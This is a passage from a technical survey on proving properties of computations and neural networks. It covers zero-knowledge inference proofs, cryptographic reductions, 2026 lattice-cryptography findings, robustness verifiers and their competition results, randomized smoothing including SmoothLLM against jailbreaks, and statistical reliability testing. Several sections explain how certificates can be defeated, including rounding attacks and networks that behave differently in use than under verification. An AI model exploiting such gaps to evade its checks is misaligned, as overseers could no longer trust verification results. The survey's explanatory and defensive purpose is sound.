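| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 174 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

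The systems ran on different hardware, with different security levels and input lengths, so the table gives only a rough comparison. For zkGPT, running the model alone took less than a tenth of a second, and proving took about 1,560 times as long. Sanjaya and colleagues made zkGPT's proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that run in parallel. The figure for Attestable comes from its vendor's blog. The reported speed is faster than people read and much faster than the other systems, even though the model is much larger.

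Weaker checks are faster. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to all the values in a calculation within 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Each run leaves most of the calculation unchecked, so the protocol gives less protection against a small change elsewhere.

Cryptographic proofs can also cover a model's measured performance. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed score on text that an auditor chooses. For models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, generating a proof took 16 to 131 seconds and checking it took under half a second. Such a proof is closer to a guarantee of quality, but it covers only the chosen text.

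### Cryptographic reductions

Most proofs about encryption are conditional. Nobody has proved that any practical public-key encryption method is unbreakable, so cryptographers prove that breaking a particular method would also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. This kind of proof is called a reduction.

An encryption scheme that Rabin published in 1979 has a reduction short enough to work through. The public key is n, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender computes the remainder of m² after division by n. To read a message, an attacker has to find a square root of this remainder modulo n.

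A program that does this quickly can also be used to factor n. One chooses a random number r and gives the program the remainder of r² after division by n, and the program returns a square root t. Such a remainder typically has four square roots, and the program's input is the same whichever of them was chosen. About half the time, t is neither r nor n − r, and then the greatest common divisor of r − t and n is one of the secret primes. For example, if n = 91 and r = 10, then r² = 100, which leaves remainder 9. If the program returns 3, then r − t = 7, which divides 91.

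So if factoring is hard, reading these messages is hard too. The theorem applies only to attackers who see nothing but encrypted messages. An attacker who can get the owner's device to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choice can use it in place of the imagined program, and the reduction then becomes a way to steal the key. A large quantum computer could also factor n efficiently, which would let an attacker read the messages even though the theorem would still be correct.

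A conditional proof also has no error bound like 4⁻ᵏ. People are confident that factoring is hard because decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed, and nobody knows how to turn that history into a reliable probability.

### Assumptions proved and refuted in 2026

Miller's original test used no randomness but depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, every odd composite number n fails the test for some base no larger than 2(ln n)², so a program can determine with certainty whether n is prime by trying every base up to that limit. Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Miller's test needs only that part, so it is now unconditional. Few programs will use it, because a 1,024-bit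 number requires about a million bases and another unconditional, reasonably efficient test has existed since 2002.

By contrast, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was that deciding whether a logical formula can be made true takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had used it to prove that many other problems are hard. Those conditional theorems remain valid but no longer show that anything is hard. The practical effect is very small. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm just does an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

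### The lattice results

Anthropic's November 2026 results concern an assumption that systems already in use rely on for security. The US standards agency NIST has chosen several encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the security of two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depends on a problem called Module-LWE being hard to solve. Browsers including Chrome and Safari already support ML-KEM, and Signal uses it.

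LWE stands for "learning with errors". Ordinary linear equations are easy to solve, but adding a small random error to each one makes the secret values very hard to find. In Module-LWE, the equations also have a repeating algebraic structure, which makes encryption more efficient. The best practical attacks ignore this structure, but Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits it.

In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, describes the algorithm's running time in terms of n, the size of each structured block, and k, the number of blocks. For fixed k, the time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is much slower than exponential growth. When n doubles from 512 to 1,024, n^(log₂ n) grows about 500,000-fold, while 2ⁿ grows 2⁵¹²-fold.

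The reductions behind the standards are as valid as before, but there is one less reason to trust their starting assumption, because we can no longer assume that the time for a quantum attack on these structured problems grows exponentially with n. Users depend on the narrower assumption that nobody can solve the problem at the sizes in the standards. That assumption still stands. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions with the new algorithm would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing k, so the slower growth of attack time with n does not directly help an attacker.

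NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. CIRG also recommends continuing to adopt them, but expects the attack to improve soon. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can and to combine methods that rest on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker would have to solve both. Ryan advises against rushing to change keys, because a mistake while changing them is a greater risk than the attack.

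The same research strengthened the case for lattice methods without the special structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and some of its other results support their theoretical foundations. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence, though a failed search by one AI model cannot prove that no attack exists.

Other assumptions have held up less well. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method also designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards. The two companies point out that the weaknesses are mathematical and have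 always existed, so the older methods were never as secure as people believed. Once a practical attack exists, an attacker who recorded encrypted messages years ago may be able to read them, even if the encryption is replaced now.

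## Robustness certificates for neural networks

A neural network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of that one. For an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and researchers usually measure distance by the largest change to any single value. A distance of 8/255 means that every value can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A robustness certificate is a guarantee that a particular network is locally robust at a particular input.

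Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define the property using a margin, which is the score the network gives the original class minus the highest score it gives any other class. The network is robust at x, for a distance of ε, if

margin(x′) > 0 for every allowed x′ whose values all lie within ε of those of x.

Interest in this property began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. It became the standard property to prove partly because it is easy to specify. A researcher with 10,000 test images only has to choose a distance to get 10,000 exact specifications. A network can have the property on an image it misclassifies, so researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies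 both correctly and robustly.

### Bounding the two-unit network

The two-unit network becomes a classifier if a pair of inputs is labelled "far" when the output exceeds 0.4 and "near" otherwise. The inputs x = 0.7 and y = 0.2 give 0.5, so the label is "far". If each input may change by up to 0.04, then x − y stays between 0.42 and 0.58. The first unit passes this difference on unchanged and the second outputs 0, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of outputs, 0.42 to 0.58, and certifies the label. If each input may change by up to 0.05, the label can't be certified, because the inputs 0.65 and 0.25 give 0.4, which is "near".

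Interval arithmetic works well here because neither unit switches on or off within the small region. Both units can switch over the whole input square, so it gave only the loose bound of 2 in the section on automatic verification.

A verifier can do better by recording how each unit's output depends on x and y. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so

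ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

Applying this to both units gives

f(x, y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves that the output never exceeds 1. The inputs cancel because the bound keeps the information that both units receive the same difference with opposite signs. For a unit whose input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the corresponding line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

Splitting the problem into the cases x ≥ y and x ≤ y also gives the bound of 1, and it refutes the claim about 0.99. When x ≥ y, the output is x − y, which has a maximum of 1 at x = 1 and y = 0, so this input is a counterexample. The linear bound of 1 cannot refute the claim on its own, because an upper bound may be higher than any output the network can produce.

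### Branch and bound

Verifiers for larger networks combine these steps in a method called branch and bound. A typical run goes as follows:

1. The verifier searches for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting the input in the direction that reduces the margin fastest.
2. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds through the network, layer by layer. A lower bound above zero on the margin proves the property.
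3. If the bounds are too loose, it picks a unit that can be on or off within the region and creates a separate case for each. In each case the unit's bent graph becomes a straight line, so its bound is exact.
4. It repeats the bounding and splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

Once the verifier has split every undecided unit, only linear problems remain, which it can solve exactly. The method is therefore complete, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. But 50 undecided units can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases (about a million billion), so a practical verifier needs bounds tight enough to settle most cases after a few splits.

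The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), does much of this work on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reproduces its developers' description. The α refers to the slopes of the lower bounds. Any line αz with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z), and the best slope depends on the claim being proved. To prove that the two-unit network's output is at least x − y, a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second is enough, while slopes of 0 for both show only that the output is at least 0. The verifier improves millions of these slopes with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks. The β refers to extra variables that incorporate the conditions from each split, such as x ≥ y, into the linear bounds.

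### Why exact verification is hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The question "does any allowed input violate the property?" is in NP because the violating input is such a proof. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

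Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Suppose each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and one requirement of the formula is "a or b or not c". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this requirement fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit for each requirement, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula. Inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, and adds the results into a second total. A verifier that decides whether any input makes both totals 0 also decides whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

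One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 100 networks built this way from formulas with up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN solved all of them. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a verifier can still solve many particular problems quickly.

### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on the same problems using hardware of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 main benchmarks containing 3,373 properties. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these properties (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

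| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights rounded to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
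| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the aircraft networks. When researchers first checked these properties, some took days and others never finished, but several tools now solve all 186 within the two-minute limit. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their properties allow every pixel to change, and transformers contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

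The 94% figure comes from benchmarks chosen to be neither trivial nor hopeless, and many of the networks were trained to be robust, so it is not a success rate for neural networks in general. Robust training also reduces accuracy. One benchmark uses networks trained with recent methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. At a distance of 2/255, the best certified accuracy was 66%, for a network that classified 84% of unaltered images correctly. At 8/255, the figures fell to 35% and 57%. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5% of the 60,000 properties that the benchmark's designers tried.

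The scores are also weak evidence that every reported proof is correct. The organizers usually do not know the right answer, so they can reject a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong answers. A new tool called Agate gave 955, which its developer blames partly on a bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

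This matters most for the vision transformers. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave wrong results on two other benchmarks. Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound. The organizers still credited it with 204 such answers.

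The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 properties with no recorded errors. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it in two months. Nobody has proved that the program is correct, so users have to trust either its code or its test results.

### How rounding can break a certificate

Most verifiers model networks using exact arithmetic, but networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

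Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to defeat certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier only just certified it, then found the altered image, within the allowed distance, that brought the margin closest to zero. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that altered image's pixels until rounding pushed the margin below zero. The software running the network then gave a different answer for an image that the certificate covered. The attack worked on several implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs, but it had to target each one separately because their rounding errors differ.

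Failures like this are unlikely to happen by accident if the margin is much larger than the rounding error. But Jia and Rinard warn that such adjustments give no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the inputs or the network's weights. They recommend verifiers that account for rounding, or networks that use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the problem.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a verifier that accounts for rounding in its own calculations can certify a network wrongly. Its bounds may be correct for the network's exact output, but the network in use also rounds its calculations, and its output can fall outside those bounds. The researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in use than the verifier predicts. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attack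 is a risk mainly for regulators or customers who receive a network from someone else, since a company that trains its own has little reason to fear it.

The competition's organizers have the same difficulty when they judge counterexamples. In 2026 they ran each counterexample in a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline decisions repeatable but does not define a valid counterexample in a way that holds for every implementation.

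### Verifiers that produce proofs

A verifier can also make mistakes because of rounding or ordinary bugs. Checking all its code would be very hard, so some researchers make it output a proof that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how this works in the verifier Marabou. The proof is a tree with a branch for every split, and each branch ends with a combination of inequalities that contradict each other.

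A proof that the two-unit network's output never exceeds 1 starts by supposing that it does. On the branch where x ≥ y, this means x − y > 1, which contradicts the sum of x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ 0. The other branch works the same way. The checker adds up the inequalities on each branch. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the sum on at least one branch will not give a contradiction and the check will fail.

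Marabou's original checker was written in C++, and researchers questioned its reliability. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with its own prover, along with formal proofs about the checking method. This makes the trusted base much smaller and protects users from a faulty verifier. However, the result still concerns the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out the differences that Szász and colleagues exploit.

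The main drawback of proofs is their size. A single input can disprove a robustness claim, but no one knows how to write a short proof for every true claim, and doing so would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. Recording a proof uses a lot of memory, and according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), verifiers may have to turn off some time-saving techniques. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that removes unnecessary steps and shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, though its organizers name this as a long-term goal.

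### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the network, called the smoothed classifier, without analysing the network's internal calculations. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard form in 2019. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the network on them, and returns the most common answer.

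The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most likely class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 this is 2.326, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

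The proof finds the arrangement of classes that would be easiest to attack. It uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics (*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, 2026), which implies that the worst case is a flat boundary with the original class on one side and everything else on the other. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the original side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations away, and moving the input that far reduces the share to 50%. With any other arrangement, the input can move at least that far before the answer changes.

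The two-unit classifier has a flat boundary near the input (0.7, 0.2), so the formula is exact there. With noise of 0.05, about 92% of noisy copies are classified as "far", and the formula gives a radius of 0.071. The nearest point labelled "near" is (0.65, 0.25), which is also 0.071 away.

For a large network nobody can calculate p exactly, so the software infers a lower bound from random samples, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 688 fresh noisy copies all receive the expected label, they support a bound of 0.99 with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Larger radii soon require far more samples. If 100,000 copies all agree, the certified radius at the same confidence rises only from 1.16 to about 1.9. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) states that certificates need tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input.

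Certifying the smoothed classifier gives no guarantee to anyone who then uses the original network to save time, because that network may still change its answer after a tiny change to the input. The radius may also be smaller than it sounds. In VGG-16, which takes images with 150,528 values, a distance of 1.16 is enough to change one value from 0 to 1, but if every value changes equally, each can move by only 0.003, which is less than one brightness step.

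### How far the methods reach for language models

Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it can in principle handle a model of any size if the user has enough compute for the samples. Bound propagation must track every calculation inside the network, and for language models it has so far produced worst-case proofs only for small parts of the model or tiny changes to the input.

Proofs about the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP cover a small network but not the language model that produces its input, which is a typical compromise. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the network, which has 128 hidden units, uses the list to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks every point in a box that contains several paraphrases of a sentence. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample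 inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies properties of attention heads in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, under small changes to the numbers that represent each token. Attention heads are the parts that set how much weight each token gives to the others, and one such property is that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same token. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that respond to repeated words. For changes within a distance of 0.0005, the method certified this property for one head on all 60 test sentences with a repeated name, but for the other on only one. The results for deeper layers are not strict proofs, because the method estimates part of the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor. The certified regions are also so small that someone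 who can only type text cannot reach any other point in them, since a distance of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certificates are more useful for the paper's main purpose, which was to test whether mechanisms that people have identified inside the model are stable, and here they revealed a difference between two heads that had looked alike.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose a more meaningful region, made up of the numbers representing each word's synonyms and all the points between them. Their verifier could bound the behaviour of single layers, but they write that such verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They propose verifying each layer separately and showing that every possible output of one layer lies within the region already checked for the next. The regions their verifier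 can handle are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2.

Smoothing has a different problem with text, since you can't add 0.5 to a word. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), instead randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula for its chance of success. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, there is a 99.4% chance that at least half of ten copies will defeat it.

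The 80% in SmoothLLM's certificate rests on the assumption that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this is rarely true. For two well-known kinds of attack, the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a measured probability that the attack fails. This is more realistic, but the resulting guarantee depends on future attacks behaving like the measured ones. The certificate for images requires no assumption about how attacks behave, and it covers every change within the radius.

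The original randomized smoothing method is better suited to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, than to text-only models, because random noise can be added directly to pixel values. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reports certified robustness against jailbreak-style attacks for leading vision-language models, and studies how much the number of samples can be reduced before the certificates become too weak.

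### Whether closeness is worth proving

If no pixel changes noticeably, an image still shows the same thing, so closeness in pixel values is a reasonable substitute for closeness in meaning when the differences are very small. But the changes that cause trouble in practice are often much larger. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than any moving robot will experience. Another puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate realistic distortions, and the verifier checks all the distortions that network can produce within a stated range. This is closer to what users care about, but the guarantee then depends on how well the second network imitates real distortions.

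For text, even a very short distance is a poor substitute for similarity in meaning. Two sentences with the same meaning may share no words, while adding "not" changes one word and reverses an instruction. A model that gave the same answer to every nearby text would therefore often be wrong.

Synonym substitutions are a better choice, but models are often not robust to them. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a listed synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be harmless or even correct, because a synonym that fits one sentence can alter the meaning of another, and a text can have many equally good continuations. Proofs about a model's average accuracy, covered in the section on heuristic arguments, don't require choosing a distance.

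Robustness is most worth proving for parts of a language system that choose from a few fixed answers, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Developers can list misspellings and character substitutions that should never change the filter's decision, and a proof that none of them do would rule out a real method of attack. For a model that writes paragraphs, developers would first have to specify which differences between two answers matter.

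## Statistical guarantees from random samples

Random testing requires a source of random inputs and a way to tell whether each output is acceptable. Testers don't need to know how the system works, so they can test models far too large for a verifier. However, they learn only how often the system fails, and only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs.

### The bound from tests without a failure

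Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails each independent random test with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ for small p. To get a bound with 95% confidence, testers find the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that value is about 3/n. After n passes and no failures, they can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

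A tester who runs the two-unit network on 1,000 uniformly random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no output above 0.99. If none appears, the upper bound on the rate of such outputs is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. That bound is correct, since the actual rate is 0.01%, but the claim that the output never exceeds 0.99 is false. The tester would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. No number of passed tests can bring the bound down to zero, so random testing of this kind cannot establish a worst-case claim.

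The formula does not include the size of the system, so a thousand tests without a failure give the same bound for a system with two units as for one with a trillion parameters. Randomized smoothing can certify large networks for the same reason.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the testing procedure. A system with a failure rate of 0.3% or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. The probability that a system that passed has a failure rate below 0.3% also depends, as with the Miller–Rabin test, on the failure rates of the systems submitted for testing. That probability is not necessarily 95%, although people often read the result that way.

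Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 programs. Ten never fail, and the other 990 fail on 0.3% of inputs, just above the exact bound of 0.299%. All ten good programs pass 1,000 tests each, and so do about 49 of the bad ones. About 83% of the programs that pass are therefore bad, although the laboratory made no mistake in its tests or arithmetic.

The procedure also has to include every attempt. If a developer tests 20 different versions, each with a failure rate of 0.3%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Reporting only a passing version's clean run with "95% confidence" would be misleading.

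A Bayesian calculation does give a probability for the particular system. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what an assessor believes about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, stress that classical and Bayesian confidence have radically different meanings, although people make decisions with either. The numbers can still be close. If the assessor considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian calculation needs just one test fewer than the classical one to reach the same confidence. But that prior is strange for engineered software, because it implies an average failure rate of 50%.

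### Failures too rare to test for

Civil aviation sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for its most critical systems. This target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from one such system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

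The 3/n rule works for hours of operation as well as separate tests, so showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the first failure would appear after an average of 1.14 million years on one copy, or 114 years on 10,000.

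Engineers had hoped to avoid these enormous tests by extrapolating from how the failure rate fell as they fixed bugs. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Repairs can also introduce new bugs.

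Engineers also hoped to use redundancy, for example by having three teams write separate versions of a program and having the system follow the majority. As with separate proof-checking kernels, they can multiply the small failure rates only if the failures are independent, but people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

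Testers could measure how often versions fail together, but this brings back the original problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than if the versions failed independently. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

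Some systems escape the limit because they receive few inputs and so have far fewer chances to fail. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, but another program might receive only one a day. If each test of the once-a-day program takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a total testing time of only 1.3 years for the same target. The testers must also have a fast and reliable way to check each answer.

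Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. An assessor who begins with no useful knowledge and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the assessor should give the system a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000.

In response, some engineers rejected failure probabilities for design errors because they thought such figures were infeasible to obtain and would tempt people to delude themselves. Others accepted the calculations and took them as a reason to keep certifying aircraft software by how carefully its developers had worked. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagreed with both. They argued that some uncertainty about a system is unavoidable, that probabilities are the natural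 way to express it, and that good practice does not guarantee ultra-high reliability. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Cheap simulation had made much longer tests possible by then, but the result also depends on whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, even though it recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

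### Adding evidence from before the tests

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps from proofs about some of its parts, simulations, or experience with similar products. A Bayesian prior can include this knowledge, but few assessors can justify a complete probability distribution. If they choose a convenient one, its shape adds assumptions they have no evidence for, and these can determine the result when failures are rare.

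In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, they then use the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Suppose a manufacturer aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the cars meet this goal. The assessor wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

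In the worst case, the cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and all the others are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers, which makes the two groups as hard as possible to tell apart. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe group and needs odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. After n miles without a fatality, the odds have grown by a factor of

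e^((p − ε)n),

where p is the human rate and ε is the manufacturer's goal. This reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles. The other figures below come from the same formula, apart from the classical bound, which is 3/n again.

| Method | Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles needed without a fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | Not used | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian | 90% | 69 million |
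| Conservative Bayesian | 50% | 273 million |
| Conservative Bayesian | 10% | 476 million |

The method reduces the required driving by three-quarters, but only for an assessor who can justify the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence for this figure could come from a simple safety system that takes over when the main software misbehaves, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. With this method, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the manufacturer's goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

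Prior evidence helps much less with the aviation problem. An assessor who was already 90% confident that a system was 100 times better than the target would still need about 750 million failure-free hours. Nearly all confidence in such a system has to come from something other than testing.

The calculation also assumes that each mile is independent, but failures often come in bursts, for instance when bad weather disrupts a car's sensors for an hour. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this and find that, if the prior evidence is too weak, a long run without failures eventually reduces confidence. A system that fails in long, rare bursts can easily produce a perfect record between them. As the record grows, such a system becomes a better explanation for it than one with a small, independent chance of failure on each mile,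 which would probably have failed by then.

A single failure can do even more damage to an assessor's confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when a self-driving car needs to intervene, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that one failure occurred, enough further success can restore the assessor's confidence. But if the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor's prior evidence concerns only the total failure rate, then in the worst case no later run of successes can restore it. This is because the prior evidence is compatible with good monitors never raising false alarms, and if they never do, this monitor cannot be a good one.

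The assessor therefore reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the same monitor from the less detailed log, despite using a conservative method. The assessor can avoid the permanent loss of confidence by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of failure, since even a good monitor would then be expected to raise an occasional false alarm. Salako and Muhammad also warn, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and set of observations. The prior that gives the least confidence in a bound on the failure rate may not give the lowest chance of surviving the next thousand uses.

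### Conformal prediction

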